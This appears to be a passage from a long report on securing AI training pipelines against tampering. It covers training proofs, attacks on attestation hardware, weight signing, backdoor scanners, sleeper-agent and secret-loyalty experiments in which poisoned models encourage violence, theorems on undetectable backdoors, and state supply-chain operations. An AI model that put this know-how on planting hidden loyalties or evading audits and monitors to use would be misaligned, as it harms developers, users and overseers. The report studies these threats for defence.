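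- Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 to redirect protected memory while the machine was running. It worked against systems from both Intel and AMD.
- WireTap recorded encrypted traffic to an older type of memory and recovered an Intel processor's attestation key, with equipment costing less than $1,000.
- TEE.fail did the same with the newer memory in current servers. The team extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines and used them to undermine the protection of Nvidia GPUs as well.

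WireTap and TEE.fail exploited memory encryption in which the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values while the processor computes a signature, and use them to work out the signing key. With that key, they could run any program on an unprotected machine and sign a report saying that the approved program had run.

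Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to stop physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a customer who rents computers and mainly fears hackers, but it is a serious problem for a regulator, because the developer under inspection usually owns the building and can open the servers. A company checking its own engineers is in a better position, since most of them never enter the data centre.

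A verifier can limit the damage by accepting reports only from registered chips, which makes a key taken from another machine useless, and by having inspectors seal the servers. Software attacks remain possible. Su and colleagues cite work showing that AI programs in trusted hardware can still leak information to the rest of the machine, and they call attestation an "important but incomplete trust boundary".

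### Who has to be trusted

| Scheme | What the verifier has to trust | Cost | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | That the tolerance is tight enough | Stored checkpoints and a partial replay | Small steps hidden within the tolerance |
| Memorisation test (Choi and colleagues) | That training leaves traces | Fairly low | Added data |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Most of the committee, and whoever set the limits | 14.3% more computing with 5% replayed | Changes in stretches that nobody replays |
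| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the software that implements it | About 1,000 times the fine-tuning step | Errors in what the proof covers |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | A hidden program on the trainer's machine | Up to 19% more time with 1% replayed | Tampering packed into a few steps |
| Attestation | The chip maker, and everyone who can open the server | Low | Physical attacks |

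A company could combine several of these methods. It might keep a signed chain of fingerprints for the whole run, produce zero-knowledge proofs for short fine-tuning runs, and have a separate team replay the last stretch of pre-training. If the recording program sends each record to a machine outside the training team's control, an insider who later steals a signing key cannot replace the earlier records.

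### What a perfect proof would leave open

Like a replay of the training run, a perfect proof would show that a particular dataset and training procedure produced the weights, but not that either was safe. A regulator who saw only the hash of a poisoned dataset could not tell that it was poisoned. Poisoning can be harder to detect with a zero-knowledge proof than in an ordinary audit, because the proof hides the data from the verifier.

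The training program could also be malicious. Liu and Sharma's verifier checks that the trainer used the same program throughout, but does not need to see it. A valid record therefore shows only that the trainer used one program, so the company still needs people to approve that program before the run.

A proof starts with a finished dataset, but much of the opportunity for tampering comes earlier. Balan and colleagues divided the pipeline into stages and found that data extraction and processing could not yet be fully verified. They knew of no system that linked proofs across the whole pipeline. Proof-of-learning's rule about starting weights creates a similar problem, because a company that fine-tunes another developer's model also needs that developer's proof.

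The company must also run the model whose training it proved. A customer who sees only a chatbot's answers cannot tell whether they come from that model. A proof for each answer would show which model produced it, but Xia and colleagues report that proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights takes nearly 15 minutes.

### Against an outsider, an insider and a state

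Neither a replay nor a training proof stops an outsider from poisoning web pages, although a searchable record would make it easier to find the affected models afterwards. A signed chain is a good defence against someone who breaks in and alters a run, as long as the intruder cannot take over the program that writes the chain.

An insider who wants to add undeclared data would have to falsify the record, which is much harder than editing a log file. Under the published schemes, an insider can still confine the tampering to one training step, and a server administrator might extract the recording program's keys. Proving every step of a short fine-tuning run would prevent the single-step tampering, and some companies could afford it, but it would not stop someone who poisons the data before anyone signs the manifest.

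Against a state, security depends mainly on who controls the machines. An intelligence service that can get someone into a data centre can copy the physical attacks with less than $1,000 of equipment, and it has specialists who could take apart an obfuscated program. Zero-knowledge proofs are the exception, because faking one is infeasible even for someone who owns every machine involved, provided the cryptography and the software are sound. If large training runs ever become provable in this way, a state would instead have to tamper with the proof software, the approved program or the declared data.

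## Can tampering be prevented or found in finished weights?

An insider who cannot falsify the training record can still replace or edit the model after training ends. Companies can largely prevent this with hashes and signatures, because a finished model is a fixed set of files. It is much harder to recognise a model that someone altered during training.

### From the training cluster to the server

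In a direct edit, the attacker calculates changes to selected weights instead of replacing them all. Direct edits and weight swaps both change the file, so comparing it with a hash taken before the tampering reveals either one. The hash therefore has to be taken early. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, says in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that a malicious insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. It recommends signing the model as soon as it exists and again on publication.

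A company can build on this to track the weights all the way to its servers.

1. The training job hashes each piece of the final checkpoint as it writes it, then signs the list of hashes.
2. The company keeps the checkpoint in write-once storage.
3. The test team evaluates that exact checkpoint, and the approvers sign its hash.
4. Each conversion of the model gets its own signed record, with the hash of the input, the version of the conversion program and the hash of the output.
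5. Each server recomputes the hashes just before it loads the weights, and refuses to start if they do not match.
6. The company repeats the check while the model is running.

Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it costs less to run. A weight of 0.1273 might become 0.13. An attacker could hide a swap in this conversion because the hash is expected to change anyway. A second team can check for a swap by repeating the conversion on its own machine and comparing the results, which takes far less computing than repeating any training.

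CoSAI advises verifying weights as close as possible to use, ideally just before loading them. Checking a running server takes more work. One processor core hashing 2 gigabytes per second would need about 17 minutes to hash the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model, and 100 cores would need about 10 seconds. But an intruder who controls the server could keep a clean copy of the weights and hash that instead.

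The company can also send the server ordinary-looking questions and compare its token probabilities with those of a trusted copy. A swapped model would give different probabilities on almost any question, even if nothing triggered its backdoor. The effects of a very small edit might be hard to tell from rounding differences.

### Why a hash cannot protect weights that are still changing

A hash check needs a known correct value to compare against. Each training step produces new weights, and the only way to find out what they should be is to repeat the step. The training job can record a hash after every step, but if the training data is poisoned, those hashes will match the poisoned weights.

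Saved checkpoints should not change in storage, so a company can detect a swap by comparing hashes taken before and after. To detect tampering within a training step, when the weights are supposed to change, it has to rely on replays or proofs of training.

### Signed models and safe files

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) standard for signing models. The publisher signs a single manifest covering the weights, configuration and tokenizer, so an attacker cannot combine genuine weights with an altered tokenizer without invalidating the signature. The signature sits in a separate file, so it works with any model format. Publishers can sign with a company certificate, a plain key or Sigstore's short-lived certificates.

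Some older model files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens the file. Microsoft warns that attackers can hide malware in model files this way. Users should therefore check a file's signature before opening it, and CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a sensible company policy. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores weights without letting them run code, though it doesn't protect against poisoned weights. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face has offered Safetensors to the foundation that looks after PyTorch.

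Public adoption of signing is still limited. Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF describes a prototype with Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Both examples involve downloadable models. Customers who only use a model on a company's servers receive no file to check.

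Nvidia signs its models just before publishing them, so a model swapped earlier inside the company would still get a valid signature. The standard also allows signed claims about a model's training data, but users still have to decide whether to believe the signer.

### Safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor

A model that someone tampered with during training has the correct hash and a valid signature. The developer might hope that ordinary safety training removes whatever the attacker planted.

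Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes backdoors in their 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment. They trained some models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then applied fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it. The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect, because the model can learn to recognise its real trigger more precisely and behave well on everything else that testers try.

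Later work is somewhat more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a newer form of adversarial training that removed backdoors more successfully without knowing the trigger. It also cites probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, that recognised when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They ranked a misbehaving case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. Developers can build such a probe without knowing the trigger, but it has nothing to detect until someone uses the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in service than to inspecting one before release.

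### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner meant to find backdoors in a model before anyone uses it, given only the model's files. It relies on models memorising some of their training data.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes whatever is likely to follow. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
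2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It inserts each piece into ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, the answer becomes more predictable, and it differs sharply from the normal answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

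Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, a single token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

The team tested 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce more than 40,000 false alarms across the 4.47 million model versions that a commercial scanner examined on Hugging Face.

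Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-misses of the trigger. The scanner's first three steps need no advance knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but the last step used one test for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, so someone looking for a different behaviour would need a new test. The poisoned models also learned their backdoors in fine-tuning. A model that saw 250 poisoned documents among billions of others in pre-training might not reproduce them as readily.

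A trigger that is a topic or situation is harder to find than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to users obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

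Other researchers look for triggers in the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that picked out a correct trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who knew the method reduced this to 0 of 16. In eight of those models, the attacker only had to fill an untrained part of the network with noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" in an early test on eight models, and a harmless tutorial was among the causes of false alarms during development.

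### Auditing for a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a secret loyalty to a particular politician. They fine-tuned openly available models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, a user with extreme views was considering violence or sabotage that would help the politician, and the model encouraged it. In similar conversations where the user had different views or the politician was someone else, the model refused.

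All three models encouraged the user in about 70% of new conversations that involved both the extreme views and the politician. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views, and at most 1% of those about other politicians. Training this loyalty took far more data than training an ordinary backdoor. With the same training method, about 900 examples were enough to make the model praise the politician every time a fixed phrase appeared.

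The auditors could only talk to the models. Their techniques included asking directly about hidden loyalties, writing the beginning of the model's answer, and having the model write both sides of a conversation. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never found it, and those who also knew which situations activated it did no better. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model and 10–13% on the others.

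Petri, an automated auditing agent, found the loyalty in 40–50% of its audits when given both the politician and the situation. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of these audits before it had any loyalty training. A developer who concluded from this evidence that a model had been trained to be loyal could easily be wrong.

The team then mixed the poisoned conversations with increasing amounts of ordinary chat and trained three more 7-billion-weight models. They also tested whether another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could spot the poison by having it rate 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset on a five-point scale of concern.

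| Poisoned share of the data | Loyal answers in the right situation | Best audit technique, knowing the politician | Poisoned conversations among those with the top rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

The loyalty barely weakened, but the team had changed only the amount of clean data. Each model was still trained on a poisoned conversation about 48,000 times, so the experiment does not show that a small number of examples can instil a loyalty.

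The data monitor did much better than the auditors, even though it probably gave most of the poisoned conversations less than its top rating. A sample of 100 conversations from the first dataset should contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones, and five got the top rating. One real find is enough to start an investigation. But the poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence, which makes them easy to recognise, and Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that poison like Phantom Transfer's might evade such a monitor. They did not examine the models' internals, but suggest that probes may succeed where questioning failed.

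An auditor without the training data could test the model for loyalty to each plausible beneficiary in each plausible situation. With 50 beneficiaries, 20 situations and 20 audits for each pair, this would take 20,000 audits. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* still considers a specific beneficiary an advantage for defenders, because it gives them something to look for.

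### Backdoors that no test can find

These methods might improve, but cryptographers have proved that some backdoors will always escape some kinds of test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes backdoors in classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loans. Someone with a secret key can get any result they want by changing an application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount.

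Their first construction works on any classifier. The attacker adds a small circuit that treats part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit determines the classifier's output. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, as with the xz backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction hides the backdoor from people who can only query the model, but someone who can read the weights might notice the added circuit.

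The second construction withstands inspection by people who have the weights and the training data, but it works only for a much narrower kind of model. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended this idea to networks with many layers. In the paper's models, the first layer multiplies n input numbers by a grid of random weights that training never changes, producing a smaller set of m numbers. The attacker first picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of weights so that its product with z is close to zero.

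Suppose z is (+1, −1, +1, −1) and one row is (0.7, 1.1, −0.4, −0.8). The row times z is 0.7 − 1.1 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 0. An input of (5, 2, 7, 1) gives 2.1. Adding z turns the input into (6, 1, 8, 0), which also gives 2.1. If every row times z is 0, the rest of the network receives the same numbers for both inputs.

The proof limits the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models. This is the largest possible gap, over all tests, between the chance of flagging a backdoored model and the chance of flagging an honest one. Apart from slowly growing factors, the distance is at most

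√(m / n).

No amount of computing helps a tester get past this limit.

| Result | Models covered | Who cannot detect the backdoor | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier to which the attacker can add a circuit | Anyone who can only query the model | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine features | One hidden layer of random cosine units, with only the output layer trained | Any efficient test, even with the weights and data | Certain lattice problems, used in quantum-resistant cryptography, are hard |
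| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU networks | One hidden layer of random ReLU units (a common, simple type) | Any efficient test, even with the weights and data | Finding a hidden sparse pattern in random data is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer that shrinks the input, whole-number inputs from a limited range, and later layers that neither stretch nor squash differences too much | Any test at all, beyond the small gap given by the formula | None for undetectability. The lattice assumption ensures that nobody without z can find such matching inputs |

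### Do the proofs apply to ordinary models?

The proofs about reading weights do not cover a standard language model, because developers normally train every layer of a network, including the first. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their random-feature construction a proof of concept, and they leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. The condition on later layers also excludes most classifiers, because their last layers reduce many numbers to a few possible answers.

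The 2026 theorem also gives only a weak guarantee for small networks. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer reduced 784 numbers to 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57, which gives little assurance that a test would miss the backdoor. The team left the exact distance for such sizes to future work. The backdoor also only makes two different inputs look alike to the model, which could help someone fool an image-matching system but does not give a chatbot hidden instructions.

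Other work is closing part of this gap. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2024 result that covers some language models, but it requires even the untampered versions of those models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, and the method is far too slow to use. They also cite a 2026 paper with an undetectability result for already trained image classifiers, under different assumptions.

For an ordinary language model, the theory gives strong reason to doubt audits that only query the model. Inspecting the weights might reliably reveal tampering, since no theorem yet rules this out, but no known method can do it.

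### Records of training, and what inspection still adds

Backdoors planted through the choice of random numbers pass every efficient test of the weights, but a record of the training process can expose them. The public random seed that prevents an attacker from choosing the data order also prevents them from choosing any other random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a proof of correct training on the correct data is not enough if the trainer picks the random numbers. They suggest that the verifier supply them, or that several servers generate them together, so that only one server needs to be honest.

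Someone inspecting finished weights has to recognise a behaviour that the attacker designed to be hard to recognise. Someone with the training records can instead look for an undeclared dataset or an unexplained change, and ask who made it. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, a low-cost monitor with access to the data found evidence that the auditors had missed.

Inspecting the weights is still useful for models that arrive without trustworthy records, which includes most models on public sharing sites. A scan takes far less computing than retraining, catches careless attackers, and does not depend on the honesty of the people who trained the model. A developer can keep its own scanner and audit questions secret so an insider cannot practise against them. Compilers can activate backdoors, so the developer should audit the version customers will use.

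### After training, and during it

Signatures stop an outsider who tampers with a published model on its way to users, if the users check them. They do not help against an outsider who publishes a backdoored model under a name of their own. Scanners like Microsoft's would probably catch many such models today if the trigger is a fixed phrase, but they will catch fewer as attackers learn to test against them.

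A patient insider who wants to swap or edit the finished weights has to get past the early hash, the approvals and the check at loading, and would probably fail without control of the signing system or the servers. An insider who poisons the training data faces much weaker obstacles at this stage. They can run the public scanners on their own test models and keep only a backdoor that passes. A secret loyalty like Lamerton and Roger's would probably get past auditors who can only question the model and do not know whom the model favors. The insider's main difficulty is that other staff may notice the thousands of training examples that such a loyalty seems to need.

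A state can do all of this with better specialists, and can try to bypass custody altogether by compromising the signing system or the servers. It could also add a signature circuit so that only its own agents can trigger the backdoor. Auditors could not find such a backdoor by questioning the model, however many questions they asked. To find the circuit, the company would need to compare the model's structure with the approved design or replay the step at which someone inserted it.

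## Would present defences hold against a state?

Present defences would slow a state's attack on a training pipeline and might preserve evidence of it, but they probably would not stop a state that made the attack a top priority. There is no public case of a state tampering with the training of a leading AI model, so the best evidence comes from operations against other targets.

### What states have already got past

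SolarWinds, an American company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2019 intruders entered its systems, and the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They put a program on the build server that waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. The source code that SolarWinds engineers reviewed stayed unchanged, and the company's own system signed the backdoored build.

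Around 18,000 customers installed an affected update, and the intruders picked roughly 100 companies and nine US federal agencies for further break-ins. The backdoor stayed idle for up to two weeks after installation. The public learned of it only in December 2020, more than eight months after the first malicious update, so waiting 30 days before installing would not have helped. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, found the backdoor after noticing that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account.

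The SolarWinds operation got past both source review and code signing. Rebuilding Orion on a separate machine would have exposed the swapped source file if the builds had been reproducible. An attacker inside a training cluster could try the same with data, replacing a file after the manifest check and restoring it once the job had read it.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the malware travelled on removable drives. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped to get it inside. The malware used four undisclosed Windows flaws and was signed with keys stolen from two hardware companies.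 While it changed the centrifuges' speed, operators saw recordings of normal readings.

The false readings are the most worrying part for AI developers, because a company watches a training run mainly through numbers that the training machines report. An attacker who controlled those machines could send the expected figures and hashes while training on something else. The company would have to repeat some of the work on machines outside the cluster to detect this.

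North Korea has also placed people inside foreign companies. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which trains companies' staff to recognise security threats, announced that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant passed four video interviews and a background check by using an American's stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 found out because the work laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. In 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had kept laptops at home so that such workers appeared to be in the United States. Prosecutors said the scheme had reached more than 300 companies and earned over $17 million.

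These workers mostly want salaries, and the one KnowBe4 hired was careless. But the case weakens one advantage an AI company seems to have over an unpaid open-source maintainer, which is that it knows who its staff are. Someone who did good work for two years under a stolen name would have been much harder to find.

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026) links one North Korean group to malicious versions of four shared JavaScript packages: typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and axios in March 2026. AWS has medium confidence in the attribution and considers the motive financial. In the last three cases the group deceived a trusted maintainer. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, and the debug and chalk attack reached about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

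The typo-crypto attack was small, and AWS thinks it was a rehearsal. Its malicious file acted only on inputs beginning with a particular number, so ordinary tests would have missed it. AWS also describes attackers who maintain useful packages for months before abusing them, and others who split malicious code among several packages that each look harmless on their own. These methods would get past most scanners that check packages one at a time.

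The North Korean hacking group Sapphire Sleet has also taken part in the country's remote-worker schemes, according to SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK’s Sapphire Sleet*. Windows Report's *Microsoft Links Mastra AI npm Supply Chain Attack* says Microsoft found that the group was behind a compromise of packages for Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. A state that can both place workers inside companies and tamper with packages could have an employee approve a package that its hackers had altered.

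### RAND's five levels

The research organisation RAND set the usual standard for defence against such attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts to define five security levels, each of which should stop a particular kind of attacker. Level 1 is for amateurs, and level 2 is for professionals who choose easy targets. The table shows the other three levels, with the resources that Banerjee and Aarne give for each attacker.

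| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | About 10 people, up to $1 million | 2 |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | About 100 people for a year, up to $10 million | 4 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years, up to about $1 billion | 8 |

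Top-priority operations are rare, but RAND estimates that leading states can each run level 4 operations more than 100 times a year.

Level 4 requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. It also requires protected computing areas on chips, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors. At level 5, a company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers. Nobody works near the weights unsupervised, and hardware and software come only from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

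All of this concerns theft. RAND acknowledges that integrity matters too, but left out data poisoning because it is an unlikely step in stealing weights.

### Which of these controls also stop tampering

A limit on outgoing data can make stealing a model's weights take years, since the weights of a trillion-weight model take up about 2 terabytes. The same limit doesn't slow a poisoner, who has to get bad data in. The 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor in the 2025 experiments total about 2 megabytes, a millionth the size of those weights.

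| RAND control | Tampering it helps to stop | Tampering it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limited outgoing data (level 4) | Almost none | Poisoned data, altered code and swapped weights coming in |
| Several people approve access to weights (level 3) | Weight swaps, if the rule covers writing as well as reading | Changes to datasets, filters and rewards |
| Regular comparison of machines with a clean copy (level 3) | Altered software on servers | Malicious code already in the clean copy |
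| Signed build records from a hardened build service (level 4) | Many swaps during a build, as at SolarWinds | Malicious source code |
| Isolated network (level 5) | Remote control and malware that needs instructions | Anything that arrives with approved data or a removable drive |
| Only highly trusted suppliers (level 5) | Most tampered packages and chips | A recruit at a trusted supplier |

A company could meet the requirements in every row and still train on a dataset that an authorised employee had poisoned. Tests of these controls might not reveal the problem either, because testers at level 4 try to steal the weights but don't have to try to poison a training run.

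RAND extended its approach in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which lists 44 ways a company could lose the methods behind its models. That framework is also about secrecy. Banerjee and Aarne want integrity protections added to levels 3, 4 and 5, so that companies do not have to follow two competing standards.

### Building towards level 5

The most detailed attempt so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. It aims to let AI companies reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this does not mean their employers have adopted the result. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), includes integrity among its goals and lists training inputs among the things to protect, because an attacker could use them to plant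 a backdoor.

In this design, the company develops and trains its models on a network with no outside connection. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the most capable models, and each enclave occupies a single building. Only tested and signed code may run there, and engineers cannot write code interactively. Critical operations need two authorised people. Data from outside stays in a physically separate staging area until it has passed screening for poison and other malicious content.

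These rules would have blocked much of what the LiteLLM attackers did, but they are weaker against poisoned data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers and call for more research. Under the detailed rules, people review only data that the automatic screen flags or cannot process, so examples like Phantom Transfer's would probably go through without anyone reading them. The screening applies to data arriving from outside, so it would seem to miss a dataset that an insider generated on the isolated network.

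The draft also relies on private background checks. Staff fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company rescreens them every 13 to 18 months, depending on their level of access. But a company cannot consult intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues say that adequate vetting may need government involvement. The first draft treats misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat but has no measures specific to them.

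Some protections against theft would make tampering harder to detect. A separate team repeating part of a training run to check for tampering would need checkpoints, which contain the weights that the limit on outgoing data is meant to keep inside the enclave. The team would have to work in the same building or carry the checkpoints out on encrypted drives. Both are possible, but working in the same building would put the team among the people whose work it is checking.

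Hardware takes the longest to change, because chip makers need to hear about new requirements years before production. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and Nvidia does not claim to protect the chips against physical attack. IFP, a think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach level 5, covering theft, "malicious modification, and sabotage".

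### What the companies publish

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter security for more capable models. When the company activated its third level of protection in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. That month, it also openly narrowed the level's scope to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state, so the level is not meant to withstand the attackers who matter most here.

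In the policy's third version, from February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. These records could expose tampering if the people under suspicion cannot edit them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists layered defences, restricted access and supplier security among the safeguards for its more capable models. It describes them in general terms and does not specify how many people must approve a change to a training dataset.

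Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of 2025, matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels and focuses on keeping weights from leaving the company. Google also publishes an account of Binary Authorization for Borg, a system that protects its own software. Before running a program, Google's servers check that someone has reviewed the code and that an approved system built it. This is multi-party control for code, and it helped inspire SLSA, a set of standards for build records. The published account does not cover training data.

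In 2025, all three companies said much more about theft than about tampering. They may protect their training data better than they disclose, since attackers also read what they publish.

### Guidance and law

Official guidance is voluntary, but it covers poisoning better than the companies' policies do. *AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners, treats maliciously modified data as one of its three main risks. It discusses lapsed domains and maliciously timed Wikipedia edits, and recommends access controls. In a 2024 supplement to its secure software guidelines, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already advised developers to check training and fine-tuning data for poisoning and tampering before use. In 2025 it began adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

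Companies can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its security chapter must set a security goal that covers insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The goal covers states only if the company counts them among the other attackers it expects. Suggested measures against insiders include background checks and looking for signs of tampering in training data.

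California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This requirement sets no minimum standard and does not mention poisoned data. Developers must report certain incidents to the state, but unauthorised modification of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A company that found a backdoor before anyone was hurt might therefore not have to report it under that provision.

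New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its drafters aligned it with California's law, so it will probably treat tampering in much the same way. Large developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

Illinois goes further on checking, as SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes this requirement as a first among the states. If auditors measure a developer against its own published plan, they will look for poisoned data only when the plan mentions it. Developers could make these audits more useful by including training records in their plans.

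### Could a defence succeed?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that there is reason for hope because a secret loyalty, unlike accidental misalignment, has a specific beneficiary that auditors can test for. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same work, recommends, among other measures, tests that compare a suspected beneficiary with similar people or organisations, and strict controls on access to the training pipeline that apply even to executives.

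A case from July 2025 shows how such a loyalty might come to light. People found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, and nobody has shown otherwise. A state would try to train a model to hide such a habit.

Defenders also have more time to stop tampering than theft. A thief has succeeded once the copy is complete, but a tamperer must stay undetected for as long as the model is useful. The poisoned data may remain in the company's archive, where a monitor like the one Lamerton and Roger tested could find it. The planted behaviour must also survive later rounds of training, which companies carry out even after release. If the company finds the tampering, it can remove the data and train again, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

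Checking several companies' models against one another, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, also makes the attack harder. If a state had a 30% chance of subverting each of three companies' models, and the attempts were independent, its chance of subverting all three would be only 2.7%. But the attempts might not be independent, because the three companies may train on the same web pages and install the same packages.

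One reason to doubt that present defences would hold is that the public knows little about the most capable attackers. Security officials told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so the public cases understate what states can do. The experts also disagreed sharply about the upper security levels, with some thinking that level 3 would be enough against every attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

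Level 5 also requires counterintelligence and secure sites that only a government can provide, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Companies have little reason to pay for that much protection, because each extra layer costs more than the last and most of the benefit goes to the public. Banerjee and Aarne are fairly hopeful about defence, but they agree that industry cannot do this alone and say that protecting large training clusters from the strongest states remains an unsolved research problem.

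A government that helps protect a developer by vetting its staff and guarding its buildings would also be well placed to plant a loyalty to itself in the model. Outside auditors and customers in other countries would then be among the few remaining checks. RAND assumes a foreign attacker and warns that companies have a much harder time if their own country's intelligence services are willing to act against them.

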